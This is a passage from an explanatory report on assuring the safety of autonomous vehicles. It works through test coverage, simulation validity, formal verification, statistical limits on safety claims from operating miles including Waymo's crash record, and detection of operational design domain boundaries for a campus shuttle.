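Suppose a child steps out from behind a van in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the shuttle fails in one in ten of these cases. A set of 1,000 tests that mirrored normal service would include about one such case and would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of showing no failure. In service, with 500 encounters a day, the shuttle would fail about once every 20 days.

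If the developers instead used 500 of the 1,000 tests for the child and the van, they would expect about 50 failures. To estimate the real failure rate, they would have to multiply the failure rate in those 500 tests, one in ten, by the exposure, one in 1,000. This gives one failure in every 10,000 encounters, if the estimate of exposure is right. Reporting 50 failures in 1,000 tests as a failure rate of 5 per cent would be wrong, because the dangerous case is far more common in the tests than in reality.

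Severity adds another factor. For each kind of event,

risk = exposure × chance of failure × severity

Suppose a vehicle brakes hard needlessly in one encounter in 1,000 and hits a child in one in 10,000. If the developers treat the collision as 100 times as serious, it contributes ten times as much risk as the braking. They should therefore choose tests by both exposure and severity, and include some severe cases even where the estimated exposure is tiny, because estimates of rare events are unreliable. They also have to defend the severity weights, which are value judgements as much as measurements.

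The guidance for aviation makes this tension visible, because EASA asks for data that are representative as well as complete. Stefani and colleagues examined how to measure representativeness in a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

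P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in band x, and Q(x) is the share that does. The result is zero when P and Q match, and Stefani and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 or more as a failure.

The simulated flights filled about 90 per cent of the bands for height difference but scored 1.04 on the first measure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the target was a spread across 2,800 feet above and below it. The same data counted as "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The assessment therefore depended on the measure and on the target, which came from expert judgement.

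The failing score doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because the simulations were of near collisions, which happen between aircraft at similar heights. A data set that matched the target would have contained fewer of these dangerous cases. Developers can keep two sets of tests to avoid having to choose between realism and danger, using one that mirrors normal service to estimate rates and another that concentrates on dangerous cases to find faults.

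*Full coverage testing method for automated driving system* also shows that broader coverage does not always bring greater precision. In scenarios such as a sudden cut-in, the method covered 100 per cent of the possible values, while importance sampling, which concentrates tests in the regions that matter most, covered 72 per cent. But importance sampling fitted boundaries slightly more accurately, with an error of 7 per cent against 8 per cent.

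### Simulation as evidence

Simulation lets developers run tests that would be unethical or slow in the real world. Sending hundreds of children in front of a moving shuttle would be unethical, and waiting for low sun and heavy rain to coincide could take months. Simulated tests are cheap and safe, and Hawkins and colleagues note that they can begin before the vehicle exists. But developers have to justify that the simulator's tools and models are valid for the particular claims they want to make.

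A general statement that the simulator is realistic is not enough, because a simulator may correctly calculate when a van blocks the view of a child and still model incorrectly how rain scatters a lidar beam. Such a simulator would support a claim about approaching parked vans, but not one about detecting children in rain.

To check the second, the developers could run 40 braking tests on a track with a child-sized dummy and sprinklers, then recreate each one in the simulator. They would compare how far away the dummy is when the sensors first detect it, and whether the shuttle stops in time. Suppose the average difference in detection distance is only 0.2 metres, but in the heaviest rain the simulated sensors detect the dummy at 19 metres and the real ones at 15. The shuttle needs about 15.5 metres to stop on a wet road, so the average would hide the most important error, which is that in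 the heaviest rain the shuttle would stop in time in the simulator but hit the dummy on the track.

The developers should count separately the tests that the shuttle fails only in simulation, which waste engineers' time, and those it passes only in simulation, which can let a dangerous vehicle onto the road. They should compare the simulator with track tests that they did not use to tune it, and cover the conditions in which they intend to rely on it, because good agreement in rain of 3 mm/h is weak evidence of agreement at 5 mm/h.

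The track also imitates the campus, with a dummy for a child and sprinklers for rain. Road tests have real people and weather, but developers can't control either or stage dangerous cases. Where two methods overlap, developers can use one to check the other. For example, they can replay a recorded drive in the simulator and see whether the simulated sensors report the same pedestrians at the same distances. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend "in-the-loop" simulation, in which real components supply some of the inputs. This tests the actual camera or computer, although the scene may still be artificial.

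Weissensteiner and Stettinger are more sceptical. They argue that current simulators are not accurate enough to represent a complete ODD, particularly realistic environmental effects, and that a search for failures can find errors in the simulator instead of weaknesses in the vehicle. They would use simulation to decide which tests to run, but not to make the final decision to deploy. That rule is sensible for rain, fog and glare, but it seems too strict for geometry and timing, where developers can check a simulator closely against measurements.

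World models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, raise the problem in a new form because they can generate physically impossible events. *WM-Cov* therefore includes validity in its record of each simulated run, so that testers can judge whether the outcome can be used as evidence. If a pedestrian vanishes halfway across the road, the run shouldn't count towards coverage of pedestrians, whether or not the vehicle stopped.

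### Formal verification

Tests and simulations sample the possible cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds in every case a model allows. For example, engineers could use the stopping-distance equation to prove that the shuttle always stops within 18 metres from any speed up to 25 km/h, provided that the delay is no more than half a second and braking is at least 2 metres per second squared. The proof covers infinitely many speeds, including ones nobody would think to test.

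However, the proof applies only to the model. On the second campus's wet hill, braking is weaker than the model assumes, so the shuttle can need more than 18 metres to stop even though the proof contains no mistake. To guard against misleading results, SACE includes separate claims that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement (G8.10) and that the model matches the real system and its surroundings closely enough (G8.11).

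Formal verification therefore covers every case in the model, but the developers must still argue that the model fits the world. Testing on the campus uses the real environment but reaches only a small part of it. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods cautiously for autonomous systems and combining them with testing. The shuttle's engineers could prove the stopping rule and then measure the braking on every slope and surface along the route.

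Learned components are harder to verify in this way. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2018 that the methods scaled poorly and that there was often no specification to prove. Faster computers can help with scaling, but the lack of a specification is harder to solve because nobody can write a formula that separates every image containing a child from every image that doesn't. Engineers can more easily prove properties of the software that acts on the detector's output, and use tests to support the claim that the output is right.

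### Writing coverage as a claim

The claim "test coverage is 100 per cent" is not useful unless the developers state what they counted. Combining several measures into one score creates a similar problem. If the tests covered every individual value but only 60 per cent of pairs of values, an equally weighted average would be 80 per cent, and a reader could not tell that 40 per cent of the pairs were untested.

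For the requirement to stop for a person, the shuttle's developers could instead write the following.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stopped in time in 64 track tests that together include all 640 triples of the listed values. |
| Denominator | Five conditions with four values each: rain, light, person, hiding place and shuttle speed. No triples are excluded. |
| Depth | One test for each triple, and 64 of the 1,024 full combinations. |
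| Platform | The production shuttle on a flat track, with dummies and sprinklers. |
| Known gaps | Slopes, wet leaves, groups of people and natural rain. |

The "Depth" row makes clear that the claim is not about failure rates. Each known gap is a possible defeater, so the developers have to close it with other evidence, change the ODD or justify accepting the remaining risk.

The developers also have to recalculate coverage when the environment changes. If electric scooters arrive on the campus, "person" gains a fifth value and the number of triples rises from 640 to 736. Coverage drops to 87 per cent, although the shuttle and its test results haven't changed, and the developers have 96 new triples to test.

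## What can operating experience prove, and for which environment?

Tests can show that the shuttle stops for a dummy behind a van, but not how often it will hurt someone over years of ordinary service. The direct way to measure this is to let it drive and count the accidents. Even a record with no accidents leaves some doubt, which we can quantify with a short calculation.

Suppose the shuttle has the same small chance λ of a serious accident in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. As with a run of passed tests, its chance of covering n miles without an accident is

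(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

This probability equals 5 per cent when λn is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n miles would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths in the United States, where people had died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need

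3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

These figures are minimums. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the company needs about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate their fatality rate to within 20 per cent. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. The campus shuttle, driving 60 miles a day for 300 days a year, would take more than 15,000 years to reach 275 million miles.

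Aviation had met this problem earlier, because some aircraft systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, in which they asked whether anyone could show that software met it. By the same rule, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. They also examined other kinds of evidence, including trends in past failures, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these with testing lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion hours. By this argument, nobody can know beforehand that such software is safe enough, although it may be.

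### Adding what the developers already know

Developers usually have some evidence of safety before the first mile on a public road, and Bayesian inference lets them take it into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible accident rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But the method needs a complete prior, and few assessors could defend one in detail. When a record contains no failures, the details of the prior can determine the result.

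With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent confident, before road testing, that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Here, that prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the car's rate is right at that limit and a 10 per cent chance that the car is very slightly worse than a human driver.

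Suppose the car then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car that meets the goal would achieve this about 99 per cent of the time, and a car at the human rate about 47 per cent of the time. The assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver becomes

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

So the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the car meets its goal, the requirement rises to 476 million.

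The saving therefore depends on the initial 90 per cent confidence, which needs its own argument in the safety case. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. This is a sensible source of confidence, but even a backup that stops the car reliably has to detect when it needs to stop. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the original version of the work, acknowledged that nobody had shown how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

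The method also requires a lot of driving once someone has died. In one example with a single death, the company needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

Both approaches assume that miles are independent, which is doubtful for a shuttle that passes the same hedge forty times a day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that even a slight doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free driving. A very long record without failures may mean that the vehicle is safe, or only that it kept driving in nearly the same conditions.

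### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so outsiders can calculate crash rates. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven the most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
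| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The data include crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to people in the Waymo car, in other vehicles or on foot. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes, three of which involved a serious injury or death. Applied to these counts, the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.002 to 0.032 for crashes involving serious injury or death. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap between Waymo and the benchmark.

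The intervals do not cover errors in the benchmark itself, which Waymo builds from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. The company counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, because some streets are more dangerous than others, and calls the result a dynamic benchmark. Suppose people crash five times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and Waymo drives 80 per cent of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs. The benchmark would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 crashes per million miles, however human drivers divide their miles between the two areas.

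Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the human benchmark to compensate. This correction is disputable because it uses national figures and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent below it.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The latest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type against 404 predicted by the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear injury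 crashes against 169 predicted. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It judged for itself which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, and estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. The institute could not make this comparison for Waymo's competitors because it had no mileage for them.

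### Why a rate belongs to an environment

Suppose a company has driven 90 million miles in dry weather and 10 million in rain, all without a serious accident. Pooling the miles gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 3 serious accidents per 100 million miles. The company then plans to launch in a city where half of all driving is in rain.

| Conditions | Clean miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
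|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90 million | 3.3 |
| Wet | 10 million | 30 |
| Pooled | 100 million | 3 |

In the new city, the limit is the average of the dry and wet ones:

0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 30 ≈ 17 per 100 million miles

This is more than five times the pooled figure, although the cars and their record are the same. The joint confidence is also lower, at least 90 per cent, because each separate limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low could therefore reach 10 per cent. Calculating a single limit for both conditions together gives a slightly better result, 15 per 100 million miles at 95 per cent confidence. That is the rate if all the danger is in the rain, and 10 million clean wet miles are too few to rule this out.

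The pooled limit of 3 is correct only for a place where one mile in ten is wet. To lower the wet limit to 3, the company would need 100 million clean miles in rain. More dry miles would lower only the pooled limit.

Waymo's results by city show how much the surroundings matter, even for human drivers.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
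| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, so the same crash rate could be excellent in one city and mediocre in the other. Waymo's advantage over the benchmark also varies, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. The overall figure of 82 per cent would therefore change if Waymo moved cars between cities, even if its driving stayed the same.

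Some of the city figures rest on very little data. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Dividing 3 by that mileage gives an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record is compatible with Waymo having a higher rate of serious crashes there than human drivers. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had none, the limit is 0.04 against a benchmark of 0.15, which is much stronger evidence.

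Matching by location accounts for some differences in conditions, since human drivers on a foggy San Francisco street face the same fog. But Waymo notes that human crash rates are higher late at night, and that it can't adjust for this because the mileage data don't include the time of day. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so its 271 million miles of driving would provide almost no evidence about winter conditions for a launch in Minneapolis.

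### Carrying evidence to a new city

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that companies tend to reuse either all of their old evidence in a new place or none of it. Neither choice makes much sense, because miles driven in Phoenix provide some evidence about Austin, but less than miles driven in Austin.

Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course by extending conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles without a death in City A and wants the same 95 per cent confidence for City B. The assessor states how confident they are that the fatality rate in B is no higher than in A, and the method calculates how many more miles the company needs.

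| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has a one-in-a-hundred doubt that the car is no worse in B than in A, the company must drive 19 million miles in B. At 80 per cent confidence, it must drive more miles in B than it drove in A, because the assessor had strong grounds to think the car met its goal in A but only believes it is probably no worse in B. At that confidence, a much longer record in A would eventually weaken the case for B, because it would increasingly suggest that the car suits A unusually well.

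Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried a similar calculation for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their illustration, difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones, which they take as grounds for 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand clean scenarios in winter then replace about 120 in summer. The saving is modest, even though the car is moving to easier conditions. A company going from a dry city to a wet one could hardly claim 90 per cent confidence that the new city is no worse, so under this method its old miles would replace few scenarios there.

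Actuaries have the same problem when they set premiums for a city where robotaxis have not yet operated. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, based a model on 648 Waymo crashes from four cities, most of them probably minor, and a measure of how similar cities are in their roads, population and past accidents. By this measure, Boston was most like San Francisco. The model predicted 1.2 crashes per million miles in Boston, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 8.3, an almost 60-fold range.

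Even that wide interval may be too optimistic. Jang's predictions for Boston, Miami and Denver are all near 1 crash per million miles, while observed rates in the four other cities ranged from 2.9 to 10.2. This is probably because the predictions leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes. Including it would put Boston at about 7, close to San Francisco. Jang also found that the similarity measure predicted a left-out city no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that detecting a benefit would require about twelve cities.

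### Carrying evidence to new software

A software update can invalidate past miles as evidence of safety, even if the car keeps driving in the same places. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average until an update introduces a serious fault. Many versions of Waymo's software contributed to the 271 million miles, and the current version drove only some of them.

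An improving record is not enough to show that a company's newest version is probably its best. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tested predictions based on such trends, using 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver had to take over. After correcting for past errors, most of their models agreed that the cars would typically go about 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless advised against using such trends to support safety claims. If the latest update had made the car much more dangerous, the models would have kept predicting improvement until the next failure.

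Waymo says it pools miles across versions because splitting them would leave too few in each group to detect a difference. It adds that studies of other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, also pool different products. Waymo assesses each release separately before launch and uses the crash record to check whether that assessment works. This is a reasonable use of the data, because if dozens of releases have passed the same checks and then driven safely, the checks deserve some trust. But the record is weaker evidence that the checks work for an unusually large change, such as new sensors, than for a routine update.

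The table for City A and City B applies equally to an old and a new version of the software. The 99 per cent row would suit a small, thoroughly tested correction, but few assessors could defend that figure for a retrained driving model.

Gradual deployment limits the harm if the assessor is wrong. Bishop and colleagues call the approach "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe it in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a company starts with few enough miles that an accident is unlikely even on cautious assumptions, then uses each accident-free period to justify a larger one. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider such staged launches inevitable because any claim made beforehand has a real chance of being wrong.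 The first people who share the road with the new version still face that risk, but the method keeps their number small.

### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

Koopman considers the usual benchmark, the average human driver, too easy. That average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and cars more than 20 years old, while a robotaxi is new and full of safety equipment. A robotaxi could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober adult in a modern car.

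Waymo replies that its benchmark is meant to measure how its cars change the safety of the streets as they are. It would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance claims offer a partial test. Waymo reports that in a study of 25 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles, and 90 per cent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the effect of drunk and inexperienced drivers remains unmeasured.

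Another objection concerns remote assistance. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that companies play down how much their cars depend on people, and cite a power cut that stranded robotaxis across a city when too few remote staff were available. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of its design. Its crash rate is still a fair measure of the service, because the cars had that help during the miles counted, but it measures the cars and staff together. If the company doubled the number of cars per assistant, the old rate would no longer apply.

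Waymo and its critics largely agree that there is too little data to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman says that no company has enough for a credible conclusion about fatality rates, and Waymo says that it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways and motorcycles. Waymo puts deaths in the same category as serious injuries. It argues that its cars should avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which is plausible but is not evidence from operating experience.

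Averages can also hide concentrations of risk, which Koopman calls risk hot spots. He imagines a country where driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call those cars safe. Waymo's breakdown by crash type partly addresses this concern. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, so they do not seem to have shifted risk onto pedestrians. But "pedestrian" is a broad category, and seven crashes are too few to show whether children or wheelchair users fare worse than others.

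The detail in a company's own logs matters for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. If the logs record only that the monitor failed four times, an assessor cannot tell whether it made four needless stops or missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. More detailed logs help but leave some cases uncertain. For example, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to find out whether the braking was necessary.

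### Which claims the record can support

The table sets out what a crash record like Waymo's contributes to some claims that a safety case might contain.

| Claim | Contribution of the crash record |
|---|---|
| The fleet has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. | Strong and direct support |
| The company's checks before each release work. | Support that grows with each release that drives safely |
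| The next release will be as safe as the last. | Little, without separate evidence that the change did no harm |
| The cars are safe in a city with regular snow. | Almost none |
| The cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. | Not enough miles yet |
| The developers have mitigated every hazardous scenario (G3). | Counterexamples only |

Operating experience can disprove G3 with a single crash but cannot prove it, no matter how many safe miles a fleet drives. If a particular mistake causes a death once in 500 million miles, a fleet could easily drive 271 million miles without such a death. Developers therefore still need the hazard analysis and the tests, however good the record becomes.

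Few operators have mileage close to Waymo's. The campus shuttle covers about 18,000 miles a year, so a year without an injury gives an upper limit of 167 injury crashes per million miles, 44 times the average human benchmark in Waymo's cities. The university would do better to measure something more frequent, such as how often the shuttle brakes late for a pedestrian, and then argue separately that late braking predicts injury risk.

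The operating record provides even less evidence for G7, the claim about operation outside the ODD. If rain exceeds the shuttle's limit 20 times in a year and nobody gets hurt, the chance of an injury on each occasion could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This calculation requires the operator to record every occasion when the shuttle leaves its ODD.

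## What must be argued about reaching or crossing the limits?

The tests and miles that support G1 come from inside the ODD, so G7, the claim that the shuttle remains safe outside it, needs an argument of its own. Hawkins and colleagues set this argument out in Stage 7 of SACE. They begin with the ways in which a system can end up outside its limits while still driving itself:

- The surroundings change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road.
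- The system fails to recognise the boundary, or recognises it too late.
- The boundary is unclear. An agricultural robot may be allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and sleet has no sharp dividing line from either.
- The system knows that it is outside but cannot hand over control, so carrying on is the safest choice left.
- The system takes too long to leave autonomous mode, which can mean seconds or minutes.

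Three claims support G7: the shuttle detects when it is leaving its ODD (G7.1), follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODD (G7.2), and stays safe during every transition across the boundary (G7.3).

For G7.2, the developers have to describe the conditions outside the ODD and analyse what could go wrong there, for example with HAZOP or STPA. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this description will be incomplete, but even a partial analysis can show that a standard emergency response is wrong in some places. In one of their examples, a storm blows a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. Landing immediately may be sensible over a field, but not over water.

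### Four states and the moves between them

Two facts matter at the boundary: whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, and whether it is driving itself. Together they give four states.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself | State 1: the shuttle carries passengers in light rain. | State 2: a cloudburst has begun and the shuttle is still driving itself. |
| Not driving itself | State 3: a technician drives the shuttle along its route by hand. | State 4: a technician drives it to the depot in snow. |

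According to Hawkins and colleagues, the system should never move from State 3 or State 4 to State 2. In both transitions, it starts driving itself outside its ODD. For example, a technician might press the button for autonomous mode in the snow, and the shuttle might switch to it. An interlock can block the request, but only if the shuttle detects that it is snowing, so the claim that these transitions never happen depends partly on G7.1.

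The four states come from *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of the MISRA consortium. The paper applies them to a feature that drives a car in motorway traffic jams, and organises the whole argument by state, with a claim for each. For States 1 and 2, the developers argue that the feature causes no unreasonable risk while the car is in that state or leaving it. For States 3 and 4, they need to consider only the moment of leaving, because the feature is switched off until then.

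This structure covers driving outside the ODD, which the top claim of MISRA's 2024 argument does not. It also includes the claim, absent from SACE, that the feature will never itself cause the car to leave the ODD, for example by steering off the motorway. But it covers only the feature's intended behaviour, and Birch and colleagues leave faults and cyberattacks to later work.

The two approaches also differ over diagonal moves, such as from State 1 straight to State 4. Birch and colleagues leave these out because the car would have to cross the boundary and switch off the feature at the same instant. SACE's diagram omits them too, but its table of transitions includes them. The MISRA treatment is more useful to a safety engineer because a shuttle that takes 30 seconds to notice a cloudburst spends that time in State 2, and an analysis that jumps from State 1 to State 4 could leave out the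 most dangerous part of the event.

Neither version fits a driverless shuttle perfectly. Once the shuttle has stopped in heavy rain with passengers on board, neither the system nor a person is driving it. Its developers would need to divide State 4 in two and say who decides when a stranded shuttle may set off again.

### Four ways to stay inside

The simplest way to reduce the danger of State 2 is to enter it less often. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes four generic strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its ODD. The strategies come from a Swedish research project, whose final report, *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), summarises them. The table applies them to the shuttle.

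| Strategy | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Build the limit into the system itself. | The software cannot command more than 25 km/h. |
| Check the condition before accepting a trip. | The shuttle leaves the depot only if it can finish its round before sunset. |
| Fix the condition in advance. | The shuttle's map contains only the campus route. |
| Measure the condition while driving. | A gauge on the roof measures the rain. |

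Developers should generally use measurement only where the other strategies won't work, because it is the only one that depends on sensing a change soon enough. The others have weaknesses too. A car that can drive itself only on motorways may have a perfect map of them, but after an accident the police may divert it onto a minor road. Hawkins and colleagues use this case to show that a vehicle has to recognise a boundary even when its planned route never crosses one.

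Researchers disagree about how much these strategies can achieve. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue that a complete safety case has to ensure that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. Loba and colleagues agree that developers should try to prevent exits but consider them inevitable in an open environment. Loba and colleagues are surely right about weather, because the shuttle can check a forecast before each trip and still meet a shower that wasn't predicted.

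### Recognising the boundary

The shuttle cannot recognise the boundary perfectly, so the developers have to choose a detectable approximation of it and justify their choice. Hawkins and colleagues ask them to consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the shuttle could recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect it when it isn't there, or keep a result for too long or too short a time.

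Sometimes a vehicle has no sensor for a condition in its ODD and has to use a substitute. In one of SACE's examples, a car's ODD sets a maximum intensity of rain, and the car uses the sensor that controls its automatic wipers, treating the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts at a lower intensity than the limit, so the car reacts early. The developers would still have to check that this holds as the sensor ages, and consider what else affects its readings. Spray from a lorry could trigger a needless alarm, while an overhanging tree might shelter the sensor from rain that is obscuring the cameras' view further ahead.

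The boundary can also be too complicated to check directly. A drone might be able to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a simpler limit of 12 km/h, which excludes some safe flying time but is easier for the drone to recognise reliably. The permitted range can also have gaps. Their example is a medical system that can detect tumours in patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, the ages covered by its training data. A patient aged 55 is outside the limits, but a check of only the youngest and oldest permitted ages would accept them.

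### When must the shuttle react to rain?

The shuttle's ODD permits rain of up to 5 mm/h. Suppose its gauge can read 0.4 mm/h too low and takes 30 seconds to register a change. The shuttle then needs up to 60 seconds to reach a safe stopping place, which may be 400 metres away. Suppose also that rain on the campus usually intensifies by no more than 0.8 mm/h each minute. To stop before the rain passes the limit, the shuttle must act at

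threshold = limit − sensor error − rate of increase × (delay + time to stop)

= 5 − 0.4 − 0.8 × (0.5 + 1) = 3.4 mm/h

The alarm at 4 mm/h that the engineers considered earlier would therefore be too late. When the gauge showed 4 mm/h, the true rate could already be 4.8, and it could reach 5.6 before the shuttle stopped.

Slowing down means the shuttle has to react earlier. At 15 km/h it is less likely to hit anyone, but it needs about 96 seconds to cover the 400 metres. To finish before the rain reaches 5 mm/h, it would have to react when the rain is at 2.9 mm/h.

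The margin also makes the shuttle stop more often. Given the earlier figures of 20 showers a year above 5 mm/h and 60 above 3 mm/h, a threshold of 3.4 mm/h would stop the shuttle roughly 50 times a year. About 30 of those showers would never have reached the limit. Passengers and managers would soon press for a higher threshold, so the safety case should record what each part of the margin is for.

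The rate of increase is the least reliable number. Hourly weather records can't be used to estimate it, because 5 millimetres recorded in an hour could all have fallen within ten minutes, at 30 mm/h. The developers need records by the minute, and the ODD has to state the period over which the gauge averages the rain. Even good records will include bursts that no threshold can handle. If rain can intensify by more than about 3 mm/h each minute, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so the shuttle would have to stop before the rain began. For such bursts, the developers must accept that the shuttle will enter State 2, and they must rely on G7.2.

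A single threshold would also make the shuttle keep stopping and setting off again if the rain hovered around it, with the gauge alternating between 3.3 and 3.5. Hawkins and colleagues call this flip-flopping. They suggest making the system treat itself as outside its limits for a minimum period, and biasing it towards recognising an exit early. For example, the shuttle could stop at 3.4 but resume only after ten minutes below 2.4.

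To support G7.1, the developers need evidence of how often the shuttle fails to detect the boundary. For a lorry, Loba and colleagues propose tracking this in service as the rate at which it fails to detect heavy snow. The lorry has no record of the snow it missed, so measuring that rate requires an independent source, such as a roadside weather station.

### Can a monitor tell when perception is failing?

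The shuttle's safety in rain depends on whether its cameras and lidar can still detect people, which a rain gauge does not measure. Several research teams have built runtime monitors that try to estimate whether the sensors can do so.

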